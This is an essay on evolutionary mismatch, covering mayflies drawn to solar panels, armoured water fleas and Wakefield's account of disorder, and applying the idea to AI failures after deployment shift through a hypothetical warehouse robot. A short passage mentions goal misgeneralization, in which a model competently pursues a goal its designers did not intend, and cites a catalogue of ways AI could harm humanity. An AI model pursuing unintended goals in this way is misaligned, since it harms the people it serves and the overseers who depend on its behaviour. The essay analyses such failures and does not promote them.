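# Evolutionary mismatch as a diagnosis for AI failures

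## How a trait can do harm without being faulty

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that took shape in one environment works worse in another because the environments differ, not because the trait is broken. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial on the concept, gives the example of birds on remote islands, which often evolve without fear of mammals. Their fearlessness becomes deadly when mammalian predators arrive. Biologists and philosophers still argue over the exact definition of mismatch, but the idea may also be useful outside biology. An AI system acquires its behaviour in training and is then used in conditions that can differ, and behaviour that scored well in training sometimes does damage in use. When it does, the system may have broken, or it may have done what its makers built it to do. If the idea carries over to AI, mismatch would be another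 possible explanation.

### Insects on solar panels

Aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels are among the best-documented cases. Insects such as mayflies and caddisflies grow up in fresh water, leave it as winged adults, and have to find water again to breed. They find it by the polarization of reflected light. Direct sunlight vibrates in every direction perpendicular to its path, but light reflected off a smooth, level surface is horizontally polarized, meaning it vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction. Michigan State University's press release *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010) explains that people see this light as glare, which polarized sunglasses filter out. Many insects see the polarization itself. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies along a light pollution gradient* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues,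 2026) reports that more than 300 aquatic species follow this cue to water.

For most of the insects' history, strong horizontal polarization was a good cue to follow. Water is the main source of polarized light on the earth's surface, so an insect that followed the cue reliably reached water, according to *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Horváth, 2018). The behaviour seems to have two parts, a threshold and a preference. *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels* (Száz, Mihályi and colleagues, 2016) assumed that mayflies and horseflies take a surface for water when more than 15% of the light it reflects is polarized and the direction of polarization is within 10 degrees of horizontal. Among surfaces that pass the threshold, many species favour the one that polarizes light more.

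Solar panels polarize light horizontally, as water does, but more strongly. By Robertson and Horváth's figures, natural water bodies polarize roughly 30 to 80% of the light they reflect, while panels, asphalt, glass buildings and black cars reach 80 to 100% at the most favourable angle. Light that enters a pond, strikes a pale bottom and comes out again is mostly vertically polarized, and it dilutes the horizontally polarized light reflected from the surface. A black panel sends back very little light from below its surface, so its horizontally polarized reflection is barely diluted. No pond or river could match that, so a preference for the strongest signal would not have harmed the insects in their evolutionary past.

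This preference now harms the insects. Száz and colleagues report that insects choose such surfaces even when suitable water is available. The eggs fail to hatch and the adults die, usually without a second chance to reproduce. According to the 2010 press release, local populations could collapse, which would affect the predators that feed on them.

Gábor Horváth, Miklós Blahó and colleagues tested whether polarization was responsible for the attraction in *Reducing the maladaptive attractiveness of solar panels to polarotactic insects* (2010). They compared how panels and water reflect and polarize light, and gave several species a choice of surfaces. The insects preferred the panels and laid eggs on them. When the team added white borders, which do not polarize light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* infers that the insects'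 visual system evolved to pick out fairly large bodies of water and does not respond to a reflective patch inside a small dull frame. The white borders reduce the energy a panel captures by about 1%.

This experiment changed only the insects' surroundings, and most of the attraction disappeared. That is some evidence that nothing in the insects was broken, but not proof, because a change of surroundings can also make up for a real defect, as a ramp does for someone with an injured leg.

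Aquatic insect species also differ in how they respond, so a finding about one may not hold for another. Száz and colleagues found that an anti-reflective coating made panels less attractive to horseflies in sunshine, but mayflies under an overcast sky preferred the coated surface. In Mexico, Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays that polarized light strongly or weakly, with and without water, at four localities ranging from a nature reserve to a town. Most of the dragonfly and damselfly species living at each place were not drawn to the artificial traps. However, almost all the animals they recorded were males that perched, patrolled or fought, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

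### Selected effects, proximal functions and malfunctions

We need some notion of what the mayfly's behaviour is for before we can say that nothing in the mayfly is broken, even though the behaviour kills its offspring. Philosophers of biology often look for this in the trait's evolutionary history. A selected effect is an effect of a trait that explains why selection kept the trait. Pumping is a selected effect of hearts, and their thumping noise is not, because ancestors with good hearts left more offspring due to the pumping. A trait that selection kept for one of its effects is an adaptation. Because the term refers to a trait's history, an adaptation may do its owner no good today. The mayfly's attraction to polarized light is an adaptation to ponds and streams, and it remains one even when the insect is sitting on a solar panel.

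Most traits have a chain of selected effects. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells, which helps keep the animal alive. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that only the first link, pumping, is the heart's function. This is its proximal function, the selected effect that is most specific to the part and that the part achieves more or less on its own. Circulation also requires vessels and blood, so it is a function of the circulatory system as a whole. Other philosophers count every link as a function and choose which one to mention based on context, and biologists often talk that way too.

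Fagerberg and Garson object that this would give the heart, the liver and the lungs the same function, keeping the animal alive, so their functions would no longer distinguish them. They also borrow an argument about repair from the philosopher David Buller. Suppose a car engine stops because one component has failed. If every component's function were to make the car go, every component would now be failing, and a mechanic would have no reason to replace one rather than another. This second argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on how people prefer to use the word "function".

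On this view, a part malfunctions when it fails to do its own job in the conditions that selection or a builder fitted it for. A heart malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it keeps pumping while a clot in an artery blocks the blood. The conditions matter because many parts are meant to act only in certain circumstances. Fagerberg and Garson give the example of a toaster, whose job is to heat the coils when someone presses the lever and the power is on. An unplugged toaster that stays cold is therefore not malfunctioning.

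A trait with a conditional job malfunctions if it fails to produce its response when the condition holds, or produces it when the condition doesn't hold. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a solar panel shows neither fault, because the panel reflects strong horizontally polarized light and the trait's job is to make the insect approach such light and lay there. The mayfly's eyes would have malfunctioned if they had failed to register the light.

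This argument depends on describing the mechanism's job as responding to light. If the job is to find water, the mechanism fails on every panel. But finding water requires, besides eyes and a nervous system, a world in which strong polarization means water, and no part of the insect can supply that. The tutorial likewise separates the trait from its environments. It lists attraction to polarizing surfaces as the trait, the water surfaces of the past as the environment that shaped it, and man-made reflectors as the environment in which it does harm.

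### Training, deployment and shift

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the model on training data, which may be stored examples or simulated situations, and adjusts the numbers to improve the results. Many kinds of training measure improvement with a reward, which is a score for what the model did. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes the current situation and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Deployment is the use of the model for real work after training. The numbers usually stay fixed from then on, so the policy remains the same while the situations change.

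Suppose a robot carries crates in a warehouse. In training, it gains one point for each crate it brings to the loading dock and loses five whenever it drives into an area where people work. Every yellow line on the training warehouse's floor leads to the dock, so the robot learns to follow them. Its owners then move it to a second warehouse, where some yellow lines lead into work areas.

The move is an example of a deployment shift, a difference between the situations of training and those of use. Let x stand for a situation, P_train(x) for the probability that it turns up in training, and P_deploy(x) for the probability that it turns up in use. A deployment shift exists when, for some situations,

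P_train(x) ≠ P_deploy(x).

This covers situations that never occurred in training as well as familiar ones that have become more or less common. The insects face a similar change, since a strongly polarizing surface was probably water in their ancestors' environment but is less likely to be water beside a solar farm.

Neither the policy nor the reward appears in the definition, and a shift does not by itself imply a failure. Write R(x) for the score that a fixed policy earns in situation x. Its average score is then

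V = Σ P(x) · R(x),

the sum, over all situations, of each score weighted by how often the situation comes up. A change in P can lower V, raise it or leave it where it was. Say that the robot still follows every line correctly and that a share q of its trips take it along a line into a work area. Its average score per trip is (1 − q) − 5q, or 1 − 6q. With q at zero the score is a full point, however different the second building may be in its lighting or floor plan. At q = 0.1 it drops to 0.4, and once more than one trip in six goes wrong the robot does worse than if it had stayed parked. Biology has the same range of outcomes. A trait can turn out neutral or even useful in an environment that did not shape it, and *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* reserves the word "mismatch" for the harmful cases.

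Harm can also occur without a shift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists unintended side effects and badly specified rewards, along with distributional shift (the more common name for mismatch in technical work), as ways in which useful systems do harm against their developers' intentions. It adds that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

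Suppose, then, that the robot drives into a work area and injures someone. Engineers find that the cameras work, the numbers inside the model have not changed, and the robot follows yellow lines as well as it did on the last day of training. Nobody wanted this outcome, yet the engineers cannot point to a part that malfunctioned. The mistake does not lie in the scoring either, which took off five points for exactly this outcome. If training had instead rewarded the robot for reaching the end of a yellow line, it would still earn full marks in the second warehouse, and its behavior would be a success by the wrong standard. By the standard that did shape it, the robot does badly with every part in working order, as the mayfly does on the panel. AI researchers study a closely related pattern called goal misgeneralization, in which a model, after a shift, competently pursues a goal its designers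 did not intend.

Suppose training can give a behaviour a function, as natural selection gives one to a trait. If a behaviour that training rewarded still runs as trained but now does harm, is that a malfunction, a success by the wrong standard, or something else?

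## What counts as evolutionary mismatch

Biologists and philosophers have defined evolutionary mismatch in several ways. The insects on solar panels fit all the main definitions, because their behaviour evolved for a purpose, no longer achieves it and now does harm. Whether a trait with only some of these features counts as a mismatch depends on the definition. For example, a trait may do harm without ever having had a purpose, or stop achieving its purpose without doing harm. An AI model's behaviour can also have only some of these features, so the choice of definition affects which AI failures could be mismatches.

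### Harm without a past purpose

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, a tutorial by Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober, counts a trait as mismatched when it has a harmful effect that it did not have where it evolved. The harm is usually a loss of fitness, which means success in surviving and reproducing. The tutorial also accepts a loss of welfare, because a disease of old age can cause a lot of suffering while barely affecting how many children people have.

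The tutorial's definition does not require that the trait was ever an adaptation, so biologists can diagnose a mismatch without knowing whether it was. The island birds may have benefited from their fearlessness, since it left them free for other activities. But it may have brought no benefit. Mutations that weaken fear could have built up because, without predators, selection did not remove them, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. In either case, conservationists can remove the predators or breed warier birds. Older concepts such as adaptive lag, in which natural selection fails to keep up with a changing environment, apply only if the trait was once an adaptation.

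Suppose the warehouse robot has such a trait: it always drives slightly to the left of the yellow line. This never changed its score in the training warehouse, so the habit has no selected effect. The second warehouse has shelves close to the left side of the lines, and the robot keeps scraping them. The habit is a mismatch if we carry the definition over to AI, but if we require a past function, it isn't, and we would need another name for the failure.

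The definition assumes that the same trait is present in both environments, which can be a hard condition to meet. Lloyd and colleagues discuss atherosclerosis, in which fatty deposits build up in the arteries. The disease may never have existed among early humans, in which case it cannot be the trait that evolved in one environment and did harm in another. They treat it instead as the harmful result of combining older traits with a modern diet, and researchers must then identify those traits. A harmful action that a model never took in training poses the same problem. The trait to compare across environments is the rule that produced the action, which was already present during training.

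### Lost function without harm

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines mismatch in terms of function, as a departure from the ancestral environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it worse at producing them. Whether the organism suffers as a result is a separate question, which biologists have to investigate case by case. In Cofnas's example, mice may have mechanisms whose function is to escape from cats. In a place without cats, these mechanisms do not perform that function, but the mice are better off.

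So Cofnas counts the mice as mismatched, and Lloyd and colleagues do not. They may also disagree about the birds. If the birds' fearlessness came only from accumulated mutations, it had no selected effect that the arrival of predators could disrupt, so Cofnas's definition does not apply.

Cofnas divides mismatches into four types, which he derives from two kinds of trait. Some traits have a fixed job, such as hands, which are for grasping. The environment can keep such a trait from developing properly, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts an embryo's arms. The trait can also develop normally but be ineffective. For example, the pale, speckled coloring of peppered moths made them hard to see on lichen-covered trees until factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark.

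Other traits have a function that depends on the circumstances. A chameleon's skin, for example, takes on the colour of whatever the animal is sitting on. An animal with such a trait has to register its circumstances and then respond to them, and a new environment can disrupt either step. Cofnas calls a failure of the first step misrepresentation. A jackdaw learns what a mate looks like from whoever rears it, so one reared by a human grows up to court humans. The mayfly on the panel would be another example. In what Cofnas calls misresponse, the animal's responses no longer combine to produce the result they evolved to produce. A cat hunts by stalking, pouncing, killing and eating, and each step has its own trigger. In an apartment, different things trigger different steps, so the cat stalks shadows, pounces on balls of string and eats from a dish.

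The thalidomide example fits badly with the idea that nothing in a mismatched organism is broken, because the arms are damaged. Anyone who wants to contrast mismatch with malfunction would have to exclude cases of this type or describe them as malfunctions caused by the environment.

Cofnas argues for leaving harm out of the definition of mismatch because a departure from ancestral conditions often has mixed effects. People who spend most of their time indoors or covered up get sunburnt when they suddenly expose their skin, but living indoors and wearing clothes may still be good for them overall. He also points to a hypothesis that general intelligence evolved to deal with novel conditions, which included new opportunities as well as new dangers. Researchers could not state this hypothesis with a concept that covers only the dangers.

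This second argument shows that biologists need a word for novelty, but not that the word should be "mismatch". Cofnas uses the two terms interchangeably. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, distinguishes them and uses "mismatch resistance" for cases where a trait stays adaptive in an environment radically unlike the one it evolved in. With separate terms, researchers can ask how often novelty leads to mismatch. The same question is worth asking about AI models, which often work well on material unlike anything in their training.

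Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, deny that the mice are mismatched. A mouse that meets no cats is not frightened, so it avoids the harm that fear does to the body. Within a generation or two, mice in safe places develop lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and explore more. The population as a whole lives in a patchwork of houses with and without cats, so selection has not lagged behind any change in the environment. This may well be true of house mice, but Cofnas could move his example to an island that has never had cats.

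Their other objection is harder to avoid. An animal might come across a new food that is a perfect diet on its own, so that its evolved mechanisms for balancing one food against another go unused. By Cofnas's definition the animal is severely mismatched, even though it is very well fed. He might reply that these mechanisms, like the toaster, have a function only under certain conditions, in this case when the available foods are unbalanced. But by the same reasoning, a mechanism for escaping cats has a function only when there is a cat, so the mice would no longer be an example of mismatch.

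Cofnas would still have the example of the housecat that learns to offer a paw for a treat. In the wild, the mechanism by which cats learn to get food leads them to hunt when they are hungry, which Cofnas takes to be its function. In the house, it leads the cat to learn a trick instead. The trick earns the treat, and the cat comes to no harm. This is a real case of lost function without damage, but nobody would report it as a failure. A definition that includes harm is more useful for diagnosing failures in animals or AI models.

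### The same trait in two environments

Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, offer a general schema that is meant to cover the ways in which biologists use the term. It has four parts: a phenotype P, meaning an observable trait or set of traits; the organism's actual environment Em; a reference environment Er; and a function f that scores how well the phenotype does. The phenotype is mismatched in Em when

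f(P, Em) < f(P, Er).

The trait does worse in its current environment than it would in the reference environment. The schema doesn't specify which environment is the reference or what f measures, and different choices can change whether a trait counts as mismatched. Biologists usually use fitness for f. By that measure, the fearless birds are mismatched whatever their history, and the mice without cats are not.

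The inequality as it stands is too easy to satisfy. Bourrat and Griffiths consider two identical organisms, one of which dies under a falling tree. The dead one did worse in its environment than it would have done in the other's, but nobody would call this a mismatch, because the accident had no systematic connection with the organism's traits. They use the example to separate two meanings of fitness. Realised fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually has. Expected fitness is the average number it would have across all the conditions its population meets, weighted by how common each condition is. The falling tree lowered the victim's realised fitness but did not change its expected fitness.

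Which kind of fitness matters depends on the timescale. Biologists first used the word "mismatch" in 1988 for cases where natural selection has not adapted a population to a changed environment. On this evolutionary timescale, the reference environment is a weighted average of the past environments that shaped the trait, and the score is expected fitness. About a decade later, biologists also began to use the word for development. Many organisms are plastic, meaning the same genes can produce different bodies or behaviours depending on conditions early in life. A developmental mismatch occurs when an individual develops in a way that does not suit the conditions it later meets. *Two Different Mismatches*, an article on evolutionary explanations of disease, also distinguishes the mismatch between modern humans and ancestral conditions from the mismatch between a person's adult life and their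 childhood.

Type 2 diabetes has an explanation of each kind. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested that some people have genes adapted to an ancestral food supply, and that these genes cause diabetes on a modern diet. Thirty years later Hales and Barker proposed that a fetus whose mother is badly nourished receives signals of scarcity and develops a metabolism suited to it. If food turns out to be plentiful, that metabolism raises the risk of diabetes and obesity. The second hypothesis has prompted much research, but Bourrat and Griffiths say that many empirical questions remain open.

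Griffiths and Bourrat also recognize mismatch on a much faster, physiological timescale. For example, an animal that raises its cortisol in response to signs of danger is worse off for doing so if there is no danger. They regard the three timescales as convenient divisions of a continuum.

A mismatch on the evolutionary timescale can cause mismatches in development. For example, infants learn which tastes to like partly from their mother's milk. A baby fed formula misses many of these tastes and may later avoid vegetables. The learning mechanism works as it always did, but the cue it relies on no longer carries the same information, so many children at once will develop the wrong preferences.

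### Errors in a normal environment

Developmental mismatch can also occur when the environment has not changed. Some species of water flea, a tiny freshwater crustacean, grow a hard shell if they detect chemicals given off by their predators. The shell protects them but uses resources that could have gone into reproduction. Sometimes a flea detects the chemicals, grows a shell and then lives in a pond without predators. The table gives invented scores for how well fleas with and without shells do in ponds with and without predators.

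| | Pond with predators | Pond without predators |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured flea | 7 | 9 |
| Unarmoured flea | 3 | 12 |

The best body depends on whether the pond has predators, but the flea has to choose before it knows. Let p be the probability that predators are present, given that the flea has detected the chemicals. Its average score is 7p + 9(1 − p) with armour and 3p + 12(1 − p) without it. Armour gives the higher average when 4p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 3/7, or about 43%.

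Suppose the chemicals are right 80% of the time. Growing armour then scores an average of 7.4 and staying unarmoured 4.8, so natural selection would favour fleas that respond to the cue. Yet one in five of the fleas that respond will grow armour they don't need. No other rule for the same cue would do better on average, because a flea that ignored the chemicals would avoid this error but lose more when it did need armour. With these scores, armour would still be the better choice if the cue were wrong slightly more often than right.

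A perfectly adapted organism will therefore sometimes have the wrong body even in the environment it evolved in. Griffiths and Bourrat describe such environments as "normal but noisy" and call the result a simple developmental mismatch. The flea follows the rule that maximises its expected fitness, but its realised fitness is lower than it would have been with the other body.

The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply to a real case. People who were in the womb during the seven-month Dutch famine of the Second World War had more diet-related disease decades later than those born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that food supply before birth was a good guide to food supply in later life for most of human evolution, and that the famine broke this connection by ending so soon. But short famines presumably happened in the distant past as well. If so, the same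 facts might reflect an error that the developmental rule has always made occasionally. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how reliable food supply before birth used to be as a cue.

Bourrat and Griffiths criticise Lloyd and colleagues for overlooking errors of this kind. The tutorial offers only two explanations for why an early response to food supply leads to disease: a changed environment and a disruption of normal development. The criticism is fair to that discussion, but elsewhere the tutorial describes aquatic insects that breed in ponds with and without fish. The proportions of the two kinds of pond never change. The adults prefer ponds without fish but cannot always tell the difference, so fish eat some of the larvae in every generation. Lloyd and colleagues call these larvae mismatched as individuals, and then concentrate on mismatches that affect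 whole populations.

Cofnas counts the armoured flea in the safe pond as a case of misrepresentation. This fits poorly with his definition of mismatch as a deviation from ancestral conditions. If false alarms have always occurred in these ponds, there has been no deviation.

AI models make errors of this sort too. Suppose that even in the training warehouse, 1% of trips along yellow lines ended in a work area. By the formula used earlier, the robot's average score would be 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If the robot had no better cue, following the lines would still be its best policy and the correct result of training. An accident on one of those trips would come from relying on an imperfect cue, and no deployment shift is needed to explain it. A shift becomes a plausible explanation when trips along the lines end in work areas more often than they did in training.

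### A harsh environment and a poor fit

Griffiths and Bourrat present the armoured flea in the safe pond as an example of mismatch, but with the scores in the table, their schema gives the opposite result. For simple developmental mismatch, they compare individuals with the same phenotype in different surroundings. Here P is the armoured body, Em is the pond without predators and Er is the pond with them. The armoured flea scores higher in the safe pond (9) than in the dangerous one (7), so under the schema it is not mismatched.

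Yet the armoured flea has the wrong body for the safe pond, where an unarmoured flea would score 12. Griffiths and Bourrat give this reason too when they say that the flea would have done better to save its resources for reproduction. Their explanation compares two different bodies in the same pond, whereas the schema compares how a single body does in each pond.

The result does not depend on the exact numbers. Armour reduces the damage predators do but rarely makes their presence an advantage, so an armoured flea will usually do at least as well without them. In that case, the schema cannot classify it as mismatched in a safe pond. There could be exceptions, for instance if predators ate so many unarmoured fleas that the armoured ones had more food, but the example is supposed to work without such complications.

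The schema also errs in the other direction. If the safe pond is the reference environment and the armoured flea moves to the pond with predators, its score falls from 9 to 7 because life there is harder. The schema then counts the flea as mismatched, even though armour is the better body to have in that pond, by 7 to 3. Bourrat and Griffiths find the same problem in a rival definition, which compares an organism's actual environment with the best possible one. By that definition, they object, the world's rainforests would be mismatched to the nitrogen-poor soils with which they evolved, just because plants grow better with fertilizer. Using a past environment as the reference avoids that result but not the underlying problem, because the past environment may also have been easier or harder than the present one for reasons unrelated to the trait.

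Biologists who study local adaptation ran into the same difficulty. To test whether populations have evolved to suit the places where they live, they often move organisms between habitats. *Conceptual issues in local adaptation* (Kawecki and Ebert, 2004) distinguishes two ways to read the results. One is to check whether a population does better in its own habitat than elsewhere ("home vs. away"). The other is to check whether, within each habitat, the local population does better than populations from other places ("local vs. foreign").

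Kawecki and Ebert argue that only the "local vs. foreign" test should decide whether a population is locally adapted. A population perfectly adapted to a poor habitat may survive or reproduce better after a move to a rich one, even though the rich habitat's residents would outcompete it. The "home vs. away" test therefore mixes habitat quality with the fit between habitat and organism. Natural selection works on differences among organisms in the same place, and the "local vs. foreign" test measures those differences directly. Bucherova et al. (2017), citing an analysis by Blanquart and colleagues, also rate "home vs. away" as the approach least able to detect local adaptation in transplant experiments.

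The invented flea scores pass only one of the two tests. If we treat the dangerous pond as the armoured flea's home, the flea scores 7 at home and 9 away, so it fails the test that compares home with away. But within each pond, the body suited to that pond scores higher, by 7 to 3 with predators and by 12 to 9 without them. Kawecki and Ebert would accept this pattern as full evidence of local adaptation. They were writing about genetically different populations, whereas one set of flea genes can produce either body, but the comparison works the same way.

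The schema therefore needs a second phenotype, Q, to stand for an alternative that the organism could have had. One way to write the repaired condition is

f(P, Er) ≥ f(Q, Er) and f(P, Em) < f(Q, Em).

A trait is mismatched when it was at least as good as the alternative in the reference environment but is worse in the actual one. For the flea, armour scores 4 points higher than the alternative with predators and 3 points lower without them, so the armoured flea in the safe pond is mismatched. An environment that lowers both scores equally doesn't change whether the trait is mismatched.

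Defenders of the original schema could get the same result by choosing a different f. Suppose f is relative fitness, with each flea's score divided by that of a flea with the other body. The armoured flea then scores 7/3, or about 2.3, with predators and 9/12, or 0.75, without them, so it is mismatched in the safe pond by the original inequality. But this makes the comparison with alternatives part of the definition of f. Griffiths and Bourrat define realised fitness as an individual's own number of offspring, which leaves that comparison out.

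The repair also fits the tutorial's definition. Lloyd and colleagues ask whether a trait has a harmful effect, and a natural way to answer is to consider what would have happened without the trait. For the fearless birds, the alternative is a more fearful strain of the same species, which might have done no better than the fearless strain before the predators arrived but would do much better afterwards.

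The repair separates two failures of the warehouse robot that look alike in its average score. Suppose the loading dock in one new warehouse is closed on half of all trips, so the line-following robot's average falls from 1 to 0.5. A robot that finds the dock by reading signs would also fall to 0.5. In another warehouse the dock is always open, but one trip in ten along the yellow lines ends in a work area. The line-following robot averages 0.4 there, while the sign-reading robot still averages 1. The line-following robot's two drops are nearly the same size, but its policy is a poor fit for its surroundings only in the second warehouse.

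The repaired condition requires someone to decide which alternatives count. If any imaginable rival will do, almost every trait is mismatched almost everywhere, since a flea that could grow armour without using any resources would beat both of the real ones. It seems reasonable to allow only alternatives that already exist, or that the same process of selection or training could have produced. But some traits have no such alternative. RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many other organisms use to take carbon from the air, evolved when the atmosphere contained very little oxygen. Oxygen reacts with it in a way that harms the organism, and living things have evolved ways to limit the damage without replacing the enzyme. Lloyd and colleagues treat this as a mismatch that has become permanent, and they point out that nobody can make an organism that does without RuBisCO for comparison. The original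 schema counts this case as a mismatch, because the enzyme works worse with oxygen than without it. The repaired condition can't be applied, because there is no alternative to serve as Q in the inequality. AI developers can often make the comparison by training a second model and running both models in the old and the new conditions.

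## How mismatch differs from malfunction in organisms and in software

Much of the debate about mismatch and malfunction comes from the philosophy of medicine, because many philosophers think that a person is ill only if some part of them has malfunctioned. In the best-known version of this view, Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". He means that something inside the person fails to do what natural selection designed it for, and that the failure harms the person by the standards of their society.

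A disorder requires both harm and dysfunction. If dysfunction were enough, a single dead cell would make an otherwise healthy person ill. Garson explains in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View* that a definition based on harm alone would include behaviour that society condemns, such as joining a Nazi party, and unpleasant but ordinary states, such as stress about a job interview.

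A pure mismatch involves harm but no dysfunction, so by Wakefield's definition it isn't a disorder. Wakefield accepts this and predicts that clinicians would stop calling a condition a disorder if they came to see it as an evolved mismatch. He cites fever as a precedent, since doctors stopped regarding it as a disorder once they understood what it was for. Garson doubts that the precedent helps, because doctors learned that fever benefits the patient, whereas a mismatch harms the patient.

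Wakefield and his colleagues also gave graduate students in mental health several descriptions of teenagers with the same antisocial symptoms. The students tended to say there was no disorder when the symptoms were useful to the teenager at the time, for instance as a response to abuse at home, and to find a disorder when nothing in the description made the symptoms useful. But a mismatched trait has no present use either, so it would belong with the cases the students called disorders. The researchers did not ask the students to distinguish a mismatch from a dysfunction.

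### Disorders that may be mismatches

Garson's own objection starts from the water flea that grows armour against predators it never meets, though nothing has gone wrong inside the flea. Some researchers suspect that certain anxiety disorders arise in a similar way. People who experienced great stress before birth or in early childhood are more susceptible to these disorders as adults. If early stress once signalled a dangerous life ahead, natural selection could have favoured a mechanism that responds to it by making the adult more watchful. Someone who experienced such stress but now lives in safety would have the constant worry or panic attacks without the benefit, even though every mechanism involved was working as it evolved to.

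Garson does not claim that this hypothesis is true, and his argument requires only that it could be. Researchers might discover that some people's anxiety disorders are mismatches, and these people would surely still have a disorder. Wakefield's definition rules out such a discovery in advance. Other critics have made the same argument about depression. On one hypothesis, low mood evolved because it made the weaker party in a fight over status give up before getting hurt. If that were right, Wakefield would apparently have to say that severe depression is not a disorder.

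Wakefield had already faced a version of the objection. The psychologists John Richters and Stephen Hinshaw imagined a boy who becomes aggressive in an abusive home, where aggression is useful to him, and stays aggressive after moving to a kind one. One of the two answers Wakefield considered is that the boy has no dysfunction and therefore no disorder. Garson replies that without some independent reason for saying so, Wakefield would merely be stipulating what "disorder" means. Researchers who favour mismatch hypotheses generally still call the conditions they study disorders.

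Wakefield's other answer is that the boy does have a dysfunction. He suggests that the mechanism that shapes a child's personality may have evolved to respond to the wider social world and not to the family, which "evolutionarily is expected to be reasonably benign". Extreme abuse would then have set the mechanism by accident. Garson thinks this confuses the mechanism's function, which is to register threats and adjust the personality, with the more distant effect of preparing the child for later life. He thinks Wakefield makes the same mistake about geese. A newly hatched gosling attaches to the first large, suitably moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. If a porcupine walks past at the wrong moment, the gosling follows the porcupine. Wakefield calls this a dysfunction, but Garson thinks the gosling would have had a dysfunction if it had ignored the porcupine.

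Garson seems right about the gosling, for the same reason that the mayfly's eyes do not malfunction at a solar panel. The boy is a harder case, because Wakefield's answer also concerns which input the mechanism evolved to respond to. If it evolved to respond to threats from outside the family but responded to the family instead, it malfunctioned even if we describe its job as narrowly as Garson wants, because the condition for its response did not hold. But a small child probably learns about the wider world largely through its family. If the mechanism evolved to respond to treatment at home, it did its job. The answer depends on facts about human evolution that neither philosopher claims to know.

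Some abilities are too recent to have an evolved function. Griffiths and Matthewson, in *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, discuss reading, which is probably a by-product of older abilities. If so, selection never favoured it, and difficulty in learning to read cannot itself be a dysfunction. Wakefield explains that we call this difficulty a disorder because we presume that one of the older abilities has failed. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma objects that a by-product could go wrong while everything it depends on works, although Griffiths and Matthewson find it hard to think of a plausible example. Similarly, if a chatbot fails at a task its training never rewarded, the failure is a malfunction only if some ability that training did reward has stopped working, because the chatbot has no function of performing that task.

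Wakefield and Garson agree that a trait can do serious harm while doing what it evolved to do. People who study AI failures don't need to settle whether a mismatch can be a disorder, which is partly a question about medical vocabulary.

### Missing fuel and misleading signals

Harriet Fagerberg and Garson have argued that a part's function is the effect most specific to it, and Fagerberg uses this idea to divide mismatches into two kinds. In a fuel failure, a trait cannot perform its proximal function because the environment lacks "fuel", meaning any condition the trait needs. Her example is lungs without breathable air. In a signal failure, the trait performs its proximal function but responds to an abnormal input, so the response does not lead to the further effects for which selection kept the trait. Fagerberg imagines a gosling that hatches near a fox and becomes attached to it, which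 does not benefit the gosling even though its imprinting works perfectly.

Only a trait whose function is to respond to something can have a signal failure. The mayfly's attraction to polarized light and the warehouse robot's tendency to follow yellow lines are both such traits. The robot would have a fuel failure in a building so dark that its cameras, though working, could not detect the lines.

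A trait can also fail to bring its usual benefits in a new environment without being mismatched. Suppose a gosling on a farm imprints on its mother, and the farmer then takes her away. The gosling loses her protection, but Fagerberg does not attribute this to a mismatch of the imprinting mechanism, because the mechanism made its usual contribution and something unrelated went wrong afterwards. Similarly, the robot's line-following isn't mismatched if the robot brings a crate to the dock and no truck comes to collect it.

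Fuel failure is difficult to separate from malfunction. Fagerberg defines a dysfunction as a trait's failure or inability to perform its most proximal function. By this definition, lungs without air are dysfunctional, and so is every other trait in fuel failure. Fagerberg may not have intended this, since in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs* (2022) she excludes cases in which an item cannot work only because the environment lacks a precondition, as when an appliance has no electricity. Garson similarly holds that a blindfolded person's eyes are not dysfunctional, because the obstacle to seeing is outside them.

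The definition of malfunction therefore has to mention normal conditions. Lungs without air then fail to perform their function, which is to take in oxygen, but they do not malfunction. If we instead put the conditions into the function, and said that the lungs' function is to take in oxygen when there is air to breathe, lungs without air would not be failing to perform it. But they would not be in fuel failure either, since fuel failure requires that a trait cannot perform its function, so the change would eliminate fuel failure as a category.

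Some conditions, however, are part of a system's function. Fagerberg argues that the female reproductive system is not in fuel failure before fertilization, because its function is to develop a fetus once an egg has been fertilized. One possible reason to count fertilization as part of the function, but air only as fuel, is that it is useful for the womb to wait for a fertilized egg, whereas an animal gains nothing when its lungs stop for lack of air. By this test, pressing the lever is part of the toaster's function and electricity is fuel. People want a toaster to stay cold until they press the lever, but they don't want a power cut to keep it cold.

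A mismatch can also cause a malfunction. When a fish is out of water, its brain soon stops working for lack of oxygen, which is a fuel failure. If this goes on long enough, the lack of oxygen damages the brain tissue. The brain will then not work properly even after the fish returns to the water, where nothing is missing. Anyone who examined the fish only at this point would find a malfunction and no sign of the mismatch that caused it.

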